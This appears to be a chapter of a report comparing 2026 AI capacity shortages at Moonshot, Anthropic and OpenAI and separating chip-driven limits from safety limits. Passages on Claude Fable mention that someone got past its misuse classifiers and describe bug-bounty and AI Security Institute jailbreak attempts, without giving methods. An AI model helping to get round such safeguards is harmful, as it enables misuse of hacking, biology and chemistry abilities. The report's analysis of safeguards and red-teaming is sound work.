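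Two days later, Moonshot stopped selling new consumer subscriptions. In a statement reproduced in full in 杨's *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅* (2026), the company said that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its forecast and were close to the limit of what its chips could handle. It promised to protect existing subscribers' benefits and to admit new subscribers as more capacity arrived. An English version, quoted in ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026), said that places would return "in batches", but Moonshot gave no date for a full reopening.

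The company also planned to sell Kimi Code, its coding agent, separately from the main Kimi membership so that it could match computing power more precisely to usage. Moonshot could then readmit people who wanted to chat without promising each of them the much larger capacity that a coding agent needs.

People who couldn't subscribe could still use K3 through Moonshot's API, though this was more expensive. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that the API was serving K3 on July 20. Moonshot charged 20 yuan per million input tokens, 2 yuan per million cached input tokens, and 100 yuan per million output tokens. A coding session that processed 10 million input tokens, 90% of them cached, and wrote 100,000 output tokens would cost 48 yuan, or about $7. Someone who ran several such sessions a day would soon spend far more than a typical subscription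 costs.

K3 was hard to serve partly because of its size. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for any one token, according to NVIDIA. This design, called a mixture of experts, reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may need different parameters and the chips have to keep all of them in memory. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, about three times as much as those of Kimi K2.6. By Epoch AI's method, a rack of 72 GB200 chips would need about 2.7 milliseconds to read K3's weights once, compared with 0.87 milliseconds for K2.6's. The longer read time may help explain why many users found K3 noticeably slower than its American rivals, as Shen reported, although overloaded servers would also slow it down.

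Moonshot added to the load by launching K3 with maximum thinking effort as the default, though it planned to add lower settings later. Simple questions could use far more reasoning tokens than they needed. A lower default would have let the same chips serve more people, but with weaker answers during the week when people were judging the model.

Moonshot also had some warning. After it released K2.5 earlier in the year, it had to tighten API quotas, and some business customers committed tens of millions of dollars to get priority, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Those customers already had a claim on Moonshot's chips when K3's new users arrived.

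The shortage lasted beyond the first weekend. On July 27, eight days after the pause began, a journalist downloaded the Kimi app to compare it with ChatGPT but couldn't use it because too many people were already on it. His TechRadar article, *I tried to test China's newest ChatGPT rival but couldn't get in*, appeared the day Moonshot published K3's weights.

### Who could host K3

Other hosts began offering Kimi K3 quickly, probably because Moonshot had been working with them since before the launch. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, on the day of the release. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

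These hosts gave people another way to use the model, but at first they didn't make it cheaper. K3 was GMI Cloud's most expensive model. GMI also planned to include it in a fixed-price monthly plan for programmers, which would have been a fairly close substitute for the subscription that Moonshot had stopped selling.

K3's license gave Moonshot AI more control over hosting than DeepSeek had over R1. Under the license, a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Companies can run K3 for internal use without one. According to Interconnected, nearly every cloud platform exceeds the threshold, and earlier Kimi models had no such requirement.

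The largest clouds took longer to reach terms. In August, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted up to 30% of their revenue from K3, according to a Reuters report summarized in Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*. At K3's price, a 30% share would leave the host $10.50 of every $15 to cover its chips and profit. Such payments might be one reason hosts didn't undercut Moonshot, though they may just have had similar costs. Microsoft and Amazon had added R1 within ten days of its release, but none of the three had an agreement on K3 when Reuters reported the talks, so businesses that bought AI only through the big clouds were still waiting.

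A company could avoid all this by running K3 itself, but Outlook Business reported that analysts expected few to do so because of the computing cost. The weights alone fill 20 H100s. To leave room for users' key-value caches, a company would in practice need at least three servers, with 24 chips in total. At $2 per chip per hour, these cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month. One copy writing 50 tokens a second produces 180,000 tokens an hour, which a host would sell for $2.70. The company would have to keep about 18 copies busy around the clock for its own servers to cost less than paying a host for output. The number is lower for work with long prompts, because hosts charge for input too.

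### Did US export controls cause the shortage?

Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Several news reports attributed K3's pause to these restrictions. Shen described it as one of the computing shortages that Chinese developers face under the controls, and Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026) presented it as a sign of how hard it is for Chinese companies to serve customers worldwide.

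There is good evidence that chips were scarce at Moonshot. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that the controls had constrained Chinese developers' computing power and that "they talk about it all the time". Moonshot described its computing power as far from plentiful in *Kimi K3开放日*, its Chinese announcement of the weights. The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* reported that the company would need more of Nvidia's advanced chips to train K3's successor, and that US rules were an obstacle to getting them.

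None of this shows that Moonshot would have had enough chips without the export controls. OpenAI had access to Microsoft's data centers and faced no export restrictions, yet it paused ChatGPT Plus sign-ups in 2023, closed Sora to new accounts on its launch day in 2024, and paused sign-ups again for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that Moonshot clearly had too few chips for the surge, but that the main reason was more likely its failure to foresee how popular K3 would be. Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) also cited aggressive pricing, and a higher price would have reduced the queue without more chips.

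Moonshot was also a small company. Its annual recurring revenue had only passed $100 million in March. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million pays for about 5,700 chips running all year, a little over 1% of what Epoch AI estimated OpenAI was using for inference in October 2025. Moonshot's revenue had grown by July and it had raised hundreds of millions of dollars, but it also had to pay for research and training. Even with unrestricted access to chips, it would have taken a large risk by renting enough for a surge it didn't expect.

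The time a company takes to recover from a capacity shortage should be better evidence of whether chip restrictions limit it than the shortage itself. A small company that can buy chips freely should be able to add capacity within weeks of a popular launch, since customers and investors will pay for it. One that can't buy them legally may stay short however much money it has. OpenAI's 2023 pause lasted 29 days, longer than DeepSeek's suspension of top-ups, so those two cases show no obvious disadvantage for the Chinese company. But DeepSeek was still short of daytime capacity when it resumed top-ups, and Moonshot was limiting its subscribers again in October.

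Demand for K3 would most likely have overwhelmed Moonshot even without export controls, but the controls probably made it harder for the company to catch up. Measuring their effect would require knowing how many chips Moonshot had and how many it had tried to get, and Moonshot gave neither number in its statements about the pause.

The controls have less effect on K3's use in the rest of the world, because American hosts can run it on chips that Moonshot couldn't buy. They mainly affect how much of the revenue Moonshot keeps and how well its own apps work. Chan argued that publishing the weights lets a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have built, and that limited computing power at home makes this strategy more attractive.

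K3's license, which Moonshot uses to try to earn money from companies that host the model, may give the US government another way to limit its use. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would let the government ban people from simply using downloaded weights, since the download might count as an exempt transfer of information. A host's contract with Moonshot is easier to prohibit. The Commerce Department can block certain transactions with companies from rival countries, and the government could also put Moonshot on a sanctions list. Either step could cut off these hosts, which are Moonshot's largest source of outside capacity.

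### Kimi K3.1 Pro in October

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, a successor with about 3 trillion parameters, on October 24, 2026. Two days later it apologized to subscribers for rate limits and for using up their allowances unnecessarily. "The problem was ours," the company wrote in Chinese, adding that it should have fixed this sooner, according to 凤凰网's *Kimi就K3.1 Pro限流致歉* (2026).

In the apology, reproduced in 财联社's *Kimi致歉，公布补偿方案* (2026), Moonshot gave every current subscriber back a quarter of the monthly allowance, or about a week's use. It also changed the model's settings to cut unnecessary output and calls to sub-agents, the extra copies that a main agent starts to handle parts of a task. If such changes reduced the tokens used on an average task by 20%, the same chips could complete 25% more tasks, and Moonshot would gain this capacity faster than it could by buying hardware.

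Moonshot had turned away new subscribers in July to protect existing ones, but in October the existing subscribers ran into limits. The cause was partly waste, so the October limits are weaker evidence about Moonshot's chip supply than the K3 pause is.

K3.1 Pro's weights became public on November 4, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that others could then deploy the model independently. As with K3, the weights came out after the first rush:

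| Model | Released | Shortage | Weights public |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 20, 2025 | API top-ups suspended on February 6 for nearly three weeks | same day |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | New consumer subscriptions paused on July 19 | 11 days after release |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 24, 2026 | Rate limits, with an apology on October 26 | 11 days after release |

For the first 11 days after each release, Moonshot's new model was no more open than OpenAI's, and Moonshot's own supply of chips limited how much people could use it.

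### The limits that open weights leave in place

Once the weights are public and hosts have permission to serve them, a shortage at the developer no longer limits how much people can use the model. Businesses able to pay $15 per million output tokens could get K3 from several companies on July 27, while Moonshot was still turning people away from its own app. Moonshot's shortage delayed these customers' full use of K3 by less than two weeks. People who wanted a cheap consumer subscription had fewer alternatives, since most hosts sell by the token to programmers.

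The world's supply of chips still limits how widely an open model can be used. A host that starts serving K3 usually has to take chips from another model or rent more in a market where demand exceeded supply as late as November 2026. A small developer like Moonshot can gain a great deal from other companies' hardware because its model needs only a small share of the total. If an open model were so useful that everyone wanted millions of copies, the hosts would run out of chips too and would have to ration it by price or with rate limits.

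Cost also limits the use of open models. R1 needed 16 H100s to run and K3 needs about 24, and answers take longer to generate when a model reasons at length. Ord therefore argued that open weights matter less when inference is expensive, since a person who downloads the model may not be able to afford to run it. Hosts reduce this problem by sharing hardware among many customers, but agents that use a lot of inference remain expensive. The people who gain most from an open model during a shortage are therefore those who could already afford the API.

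## Claude Mythos and Fable: capacity limits and safety limits

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and gave access to only about 50 organizations. Anthropic said it was worried about misuse because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Skeptics suspected that the company didn't have enough chips to serve it more widely. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public as Fable 5. It had safeguards against misuse, plus separate limits on subscribers that Anthropic attributed to capacity.

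### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

Fortune (2026) first reported the model's existence in March, after a data leak. Anthropic announced it on April 7 as part of Project Glasswing, a program to give defenders of important software a head start over attackers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits.

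Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview that it decided not to release the model generally because of its "large increase in capabilities." The main concern was hacking. In one test, Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes these figures from Anthropic's own write-up. Anthropic said it hoped to offer models this capable to all its users eventually, but first needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

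On June 9, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5 was for organizations that already had Mythos Preview. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The same happens with suspected distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's answers. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5.

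Three days later, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable both models for every customer, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Fable 5 Price*. The government acted after someone found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the technique.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Price per million input / output tokens |
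|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | Glasswing participants | $25 / $125 |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | Paying customers | $10 / $50 |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 | Vetted partners | $10 / $50 |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | Paying customers | $10 / $50 |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | Paying customers | $8 / $40 |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organizations that apply | $8 / $40 |

Anthropic also released Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported a 75% cut in the price of rereading text the model had already processed, which makes long agent sessions cheaper.

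Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 again share an underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable's safeguards send flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5 in most Claude applications. Security teams and life scientists can apply to use Mythos through separate verification programs.

### The claim that Anthropic lacked the chips

On the day of the announcement, the analyst Ben Pouladian disputed Anthropic's explanation. In *The Compute Confession* (2026), he argued that the constraint was mainly hardware and that Anthropic had built a model it could not afford to run. According to Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*, OpenAI also told investors that a shortage of computing power explained the delay. AI Directory reported that the security expert Bruce Schneier was more cautious, saying that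 Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand and might not have enough computing power to share Mythos more widely.

Anthropic said its motive was purely safety. But *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that the accusation had grown louder by May. Outside analysis had suggested that Mythos was less of an advance than Anthropic had implied, and the company's services had become known as unreliable.

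There is good evidence that Anthropic was short of capacity. It introduced its peak-hour limits in late March, before announcing Mythos, although *Anthropic's Demand Problem Is a Good Problem* (The Letter Two, 2026) noted that subscribers' total token limits stayed the same. Axios reported in early April that Anthropic's server capacity wasn't keeping up with demand and that paying customers were facing outages.

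The leaked draft from March is stronger evidence about Mythos itself. In it, Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was trying to make the model more efficient before any broader launch, according to Virtual Uncle. Anthropic wrote this before anyone had accused it of hiding a shortage. But the draft also included a plan to give cyber defenders early access so that they could prepare, which means it supports both the capacity and safety explanations.

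OpenAI's claim deserves less weight because it was competing with Anthropic for investors. OpenAI told investors it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity for 2025, while Anthropic reported 1.4, according to Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B*. Those figures don't show whether Anthropic could have served Mythos to the public. Anthropic had its own reasons to prefer the safety explanation, since it was also preparing to sell shares and a shortage would have worried customers.

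### Anthropic's supply of chips after April

Anthropic's supply of computing capacity grew soon after the Mythos announcement. According to the SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while capacity ramped up. At $2 per chip-hour, the full fee would rent about 860,000 chips, nearly twice the number of H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI was using for inference in October 2025. The actual number of chips is probably lower because newer chips cost more to rent.

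Anthropic also signed agreements for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon and 5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Forkast lists another 2 gigawatts of AMD chips. These deals were for future capacity, so they could do little to help customers in June.

Existing customers benefited quickly from the extra supply. On May 13, Anthropic raised weekly limits in its coding tool, Claude Code, by 50%. It later extended the increase through August 31, according to its *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*.

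By October, the commitments had become a financial risk. On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies must file before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and predicted that it would need more. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) pointed out the opposite risk, that if demand slows, customers can leave but Anthropic still has to pay.

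*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in the same filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list a wide range of dangers in these filings, so the warnings don't show which concern mattered more in April.

### How to tell the two kinds of limit apart

A developer's stated reason is weak evidence, because safety is a more flattering explanation than a shortage. Four questions about how a limit works are more useful:

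| Question | If chips are scarce | If the developer fears misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Does paying more buy access? | Usually | Not without vetting |
| Does the limit lift when chips arrive? | Yes | Only when safeguards or vetting improve |
| Does it target certain uses? | No, it restricts the amount of use | Yes, if the developer can block them separately |
| Does the developer cap older models too? | Usually, since they share the same chips | Only if they have the dangerous ability |

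Fable 5's subscription limits fit a chip shortage on all four points. API customers and companies that pay by usage had full access from the first day. Subscribers had it at no extra cost only until June 22, after which they would need to pay API prices through usage credits. Anthropic said it would extend that period "if capacity allows" and restore Fable to subscriptions once it had enough capacity.

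The export-control suspension used up most of the free period. When Fable returned in July, Anthropic included it in subscriptions again for a week, then extended the offer twice while it secured more capacity, according to Claude Fast. On July 20, Anthropic made Fable a standard part of its Max plans, which cost $100 or $200 a month. Subscribers on the $20 Pro plan had to buy usage credits, though those eligible got $100 in credits to start.

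The new rules still rationed use by amount. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* explains that Max subscribers can use up to half their weekly allowance on Fable. Claude Fast estimates that a Fable session uses the allowance about twice as fast as an Opus session. Someone whose allowance covered 100 Opus sessions could therefore have about 25 Fable sessions and 50 Opus sessions. The cap applies regardless of what each session is for, and the older models count toward the same weekly limit.

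Competition, as well as more chips, probably led Anthropic to keep Fable in subscriptions. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed the original plan to capacity concerns and the reversal to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder made a similar argument, noting that Sol performed about as well at a third of the cost. Willison also wondered whether Anthropic would have to do less training to free chips for Fable.

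By November, Anthropic seemed to be excluding Pro subscribers more because of pricing than because of a shortage. It included Fable in Pro for a week when it launched version 5.2, so it evidently had some spare capacity. Parekh's report that it was returning rented chips later that month also suggests this. Pro subscribers still have to pay for Fable separately. A coding session that processes 10 million input tokens, 90% of them cached, and writes 100,000 output tokens costs $13.80 at Fable 5.2's prices. Two such sessions would cost more than the monthly fee, so Anthropic has a reason to keep this limit even when it has idle chips.

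### Why Mythos 5.2 requires an application

The restriction on Mythos 5.2 is a safety limit. It has the same underlying model and price as Fable 5.2, so a shortage of chips can't explain why customers can buy Fable immediately but have to apply for Mythos. Customers can pay twice as much for either model's fast mode, but this doesn't remove Fable's safeguards.

Verification also applies to models that are cheaper to run. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams have to apply for advanced cyber capabilities on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet 5.5 costs a quarter as much per token as Fable 5.2. If the aim were to save chips, Anthropic would have little reason to restrict these capabilities on its smaller models.

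Sending flagged requests to an older model doesn't save much capacity either. Opus 4.8 cost half as much as Fable 5 at API prices. If price reflects serving cost, sessions are equally long, and Opus answered every request in the 5% of sessions where the safeguards triggered, Anthropic would have saved about 2.5% of the cost of serving Fable. The actual saving would be lower, because most of those sessions probably contained other requests that Fable answered.

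Anthropic argued that its safeguards against distillation were needed because rivals could use distillation to build models without adequate safeguards, but blocking rivals also protects its business. Anthropic told investors that distillation had brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Willison. Reducing distillation therefore cost Anthropic revenue but freed chips for other customers.

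### What probably held back Mythos Preview

The April restriction is harder to classify. An ordinary company couldn't get Mythos Preview even at $125 per million output tokens. A developer short only of chips could have sold access to the highest bidders, but Anthropic chose organizations that maintain important software and gave many of them free credits.

Those credits committed little of Anthropic's capacity. If participants had spent all $100 million in the nine weeks before Fable 5, at prices that only just covered a chip cost of $2 an hour, they would have used about 33,000 chips continuously. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so Anthropic's reported 1.4 gigawatts could power about a million of them. The program would have used about 3% of that capacity. A public launch would have needed far more, so a shortage of capacity could also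 explain why Anthropic kept the program small.

The timing doesn't settle the question either, because the new chips and new safeguards arrived at about the same time. SpaceX's capacity was growing in May and June, while Anthropic was finishing the classifiers for Fable. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. A skeptic could see this quick reversal as a sign that the original danger was exaggerated.

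Anthropic did have new evidence that its safeguards worked. In a bug bounty program, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around the safeguards on many kinds of requests. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test.

In April, Anthropic did not yet have classifiers it trusted to block only the dangerous requests, so it had to withhold the whole model from the public, even for harmless uses such as writing ordinary software. The breadth of the restriction is therefore not evidence of a shortage, as it normally would be. The suspension in June also blocked harmless uses, because a government order cut off every customer for 19 days. More chips or money would not have brought the models back sooner.

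Safety most likely explains why Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview generally and how it chose the model's users. The company could cite a specific danger, and it kept vetting users of the unrestricted model after its chip supply grew. If Anthropic had released the model generally in April, the chip shortage would probably have forced it to cap usage tightly or charge a very high price. Mythos 5 cost customers 60% less than Mythos Preview, which suggests that greater efficiency also helped make the public release practical.

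### Why the difference matters

A developer can keep a safety limit in place even when it has idle chips. The limit gives defenders time to prepare, and the developer can lift it for one group or one kind of use at a time. For example, Glasswing participants used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their software before the public could use a model of its class.

A capacity limit ends when supply catches up, whether or not anyone has prepared, and the SpaceX deal showed that this can happen quickly. Capacity limits also do little to stop a determined attacker. In July, a criminal group that used up its Fable allowance could have bought up to $2,000 of extra usage a day with credits. The classifiers were a much greater obstacle because paying more did not turn them off.

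The nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are weak evidence for the throttle hypothesis that scarce chips slow a model's impact, because fear of misuse would probably have delayed the public release anyway. Fable's subscription caps are better evidence of a shortage, but businesses using the API could avoid them from the first day.

Safety limits also lose much of their value once other developers' models have the same abilities. In September, Willison quoted results from Anthropic's security team on 100 tasks that involved taking control of vulnerable programs. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 succeeded fully in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Opus 4.6 never succeeded. Another developer's model could therefore do some of the same work less than six months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

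## GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, on September 3, 2026. At first only a limited set of organizations could use it. Paying subscribers began getting access within days, and on September 10 OpenAI stopped selling its $200-a-month Pro plan to new customers because demand for Astra was straining its systems. It resumed sales 19 days later.

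Astra can operate a desktop computer much as a person does, filling in forms and moving between web pages. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra "the start of the AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the work people can. According to *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026), the model's API cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic's Fable 5.

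### From launch to pause in a week

OpenAI had already paused Astra's release in August because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that a model at this level might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated so highly.

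The organizations that got Astra on September 3 belonged to a program called Daybreak Access. OpenAI told API developers and Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers that they would get it "over the coming days". Thibault Sottiaux, who leads product for ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, wrote that this would take "a few days" while "many novel systems" scaled up, according to The AI Downside's *‘A Very Efficient Way to Burn Your Money’* (2026).

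| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| September 3 | Released Astra to a limited set of organizations |
| September 3 and 4 | Gave subscribers an extra usage reset each day to make up for the wait |
| September 7 | Reset subscribers' usage limits again |
| September 9 | Warned that it might have to pause new Pro subscriptions |
| September 10 | Stopped new sign-ups and upgrades to the $200 plan |
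| September 29 | Resumed sales with a smaller allowance |
| October 29 | Restored the old allowance |

In the September 9 warning, Sottiaux called demand for Astra "unprecedented" and wrote that OpenAI was "pulling all the levers possible" to keep up. OpenAI extended Astra to ChatGPT's voice feature that same day, one day before it turned customers away.

### When Plus subscribers got Astra

The exact date when Plus subscribers got Astra is unclear, partly because OpenAI introduced it gradually and only in some parts of ChatGPT. According to Notebookcheck, the Plus plan covered limited use of Astra in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, where an agent carries out longer tasks such as preparing a spreadsheet. Subscribers could not use it in the ordinary chat window.

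it-daily's *ChatGPT Astra Reaches Plus Subscribers for 20 US Dollars a Month* suggested that Astra would appear in the chat window later. But OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* still confirmed in December that Plus did not include it there. The chat version, called GPT-6 Pro, requires a Pro plan costing at least $100 a month, or a business plan. A Plus subscriber who checked only the chat window could have thought the model had never arrived.

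OpenAI had promised a reset for every day of waiting, and it lists resets for September 3 and 4 but not for September 5. Most Plus subscribers therefore probably waited a day or two, though some accounts may have taken longer.

Pro subscribers also had tight limits on Astra in the chat window. Notebookcheck reported limits of 50 messages a week on the $100 plan and 200 on the $200 plan. The 200-message limit matches the GPT-5 Thinking cap that $20 subscribers had complained about in 2025.

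### Safety testing or time to add chips?

*OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) says that OpenAI first gave Astra to only a handful of business customers to gain time to increase its computing capacity. 9to5Mac instead attributed the slow rollout to Astra's critical cybersecurity rating. The two explanations probably account for different parts of the delay.

Safety explains the August pause, and it probably influenced who got access first. OpenAI also uses the Daybreak name for models in its security-scanning product, and it planned to limit Astra's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers even after the wider release. OpenAI told customers that buying credits, which pay for use beyond a plan's allowance, would not bring earlier access.

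The wait of a few days after September 3 is harder to explain by safety alone, because OpenAI had already delayed the model once for extra testing and expected to give paying customers access within days. A staged launch could still have helped OpenAI check its new safety monitoring, which pauses a conversation if an agent may have misunderstood its instructions. Sottiaux's "novel systems" could refer to this monitoring as well as to the systems that run the model.

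A few days is also too short to install many new chips, so if capacity caused the wait, OpenAI was more likely moving chips from older models and checking that the service could handle the load. The wait was much shorter than the nine weeks between Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems*, attributes the August pause to safety and the September 10 pause to supply. In September, OpenAI restricted how much new customers could buy at a flat price, regardless of what they wanted to do with the model, and people could still get Astra in other ways.

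### Why OpenAI paused the $200 plan

Sottiaux said that the $200 plan put the most strain on OpenAI's systems. The company wanted to take "the smallest step" that would let it keep access as broad as possible.

The plan allowed 20 times as much use as Plus but cost only ten times as much. If 1,000 people bought it and used their full allowance, they would need as much capacity as 20,000 Plus subscribers who did the same. They would pay $200,000 a month, while the Plus subscribers would pay $400,000. People who buy the largest plan are also more likely to use most of their allowance. Pausing this plan could let OpenAI limit the growth in demand while turning away relatively few customers.

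Astra also used up allowances faster than OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's later estimates for Plus show how much the choice of model matters:

| Model | Messages per five hours on Plus |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 to 45 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15 to 160 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 350 to 3,000 |

The ranges are wide because one message can ask for a short answer or start a long task.

A model that uses up allowances faster can raise subscribers' average use, even though the maximum for each subscriber stays the same. A subscriber who used a quarter of the weekly allowance with Sol might use three-quarters of it with Astra. OpenAI would then have to supply capacity that it had already sold but few people had used.

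Osmonbekov suggests that computer use helps explain the strain, since filling in a long form can take an agent many steps. But OpenAI wrote in *GPT‑6 Astra* that it had trained the model to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries. People may have canceled out that saving by giving Astra longer tasks, or more of them.

The resets probably added to the surge. Eligible subscribers got two that they could save for later, then an automatic one on September 7. If all three covered the weekly limit, a subscriber could have used four weeks' allowance in little more than a week. On the $200 plan, that would equal 80 weeks of full use on Plus. Few people would have used that much, but the resets gave customers extra usage just before OpenAI's busiest days. New subscribers could also get the resets by signing up before a deadline each evening, which gave people a reason to join immediately.

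The size of the surge is unknown. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI призупиняє підписки Pro через попит на Astra*, OpenAI did not say how many people were signing up each day or how long it expected the pause to last. Сизов also reports that OpenAI had raised Codex limits in August, which suggests that the shortage was recent.

On September 14, OpenAI stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro users from ChatGPT's fast mode to its reasoning mode, although they could still choose reasoning themselves. This change would also have saved computing power, but OpenAI did not give capacity as the reason.

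### Who could still use Astra

Existing $200 subscribers kept their plans. New customers could still buy Plus, the $100 Pro plan, enterprise accounts or API access. OpenAI also kept selling Go, its cheaper subscription, which did not include Astra.

The pause therefore mainly affected individuals who wanted to use Astra heavily at a fixed monthly price and had not already bought the $200 plan, including Plus and $100 Pro subscribers who wanted to upgrade. They could buy credits or use the API, but heavy use would quickly become expensive. A task with a million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens would cost $12.50 at API prices, before any discount for cached input. At that price, $200 a month would cover 16 tasks, or about one every two days.

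A company that expected each task to save several hours of skilled work could easily justify paying $12.50, but an independent programmer or a student might decide that the same task wasn't worth the price. The pause was much narrower than the one in 2023, when new customers could not buy even the Plus plan.

Some organizations faced obstacles unrelated to the pause. Microsoft offered Astra through its cloud in 26 regions, but Constantin reported that no paid option kept processing inside the European Union. Organizations that had to keep their data there could not use the model, regardless of how many chips OpenAI had. OpenAI also left Astra off by default for Enterprise customers, so employees had to wait for an administrator to enable it.

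### Nearly ten times the power in two years

OpenAI ran short even though its computing capacity had grown about threefold a year, from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. The amount of computation it could run probably grew faster, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

The growth looks smaller compared with the increase in how much one customer can use. If a fleet of chips grows 9.5-fold but each person uses 20 times as much, it can serve fewer than half as many people as before, assuming the chips and models become no more efficient. Most of OpenAI's customers did not become such heavy users, and its models became more efficient, but a small share of heavy users can take up a lot of new capacity.

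The figure of 1.9 gigawatts is for 2025, so OpenAI may have had considerably more by the time it launched Astra. Osmonbekov lists plans for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 6 of AMD chips, and 10 of custom chips designed with Broadcom. Together these would add almost 14 times OpenAI's 2025 capacity. But OpenAI expected the first of this capacity only in the second half of 2026, so at most a small part could have been running in September.

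### How the $200 plan returned

Sottiaux said that sales would reopen on September 30 (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*). OpenAI dates the reopening to September 29 in its release notes, which are better evidence than an advance announcement. The pause was ten days shorter than the one in 2023.

Sottiaux said the $200 plan's allowance for new subscribers was worth about half as much as the old one at API prices. If the Plus allowance stayed the same, the $200 plan now offered about ten times as much use as Plus for ten times the price. OpenAI had in effect removed the bulk discount that made the plan so costly to serve.

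OpenAI argued that cheaper models would make up for the cut. It had introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna a week earlier, and users could do more with the same allowance on either model than on Astra. This helped people who were willing to switch, but someone who used only Astra could do about half as much work. OpenAI also left the five-hour limit off the $200 plan, which let subscribers use their weekly allowance whenever they liked but did not increase it.

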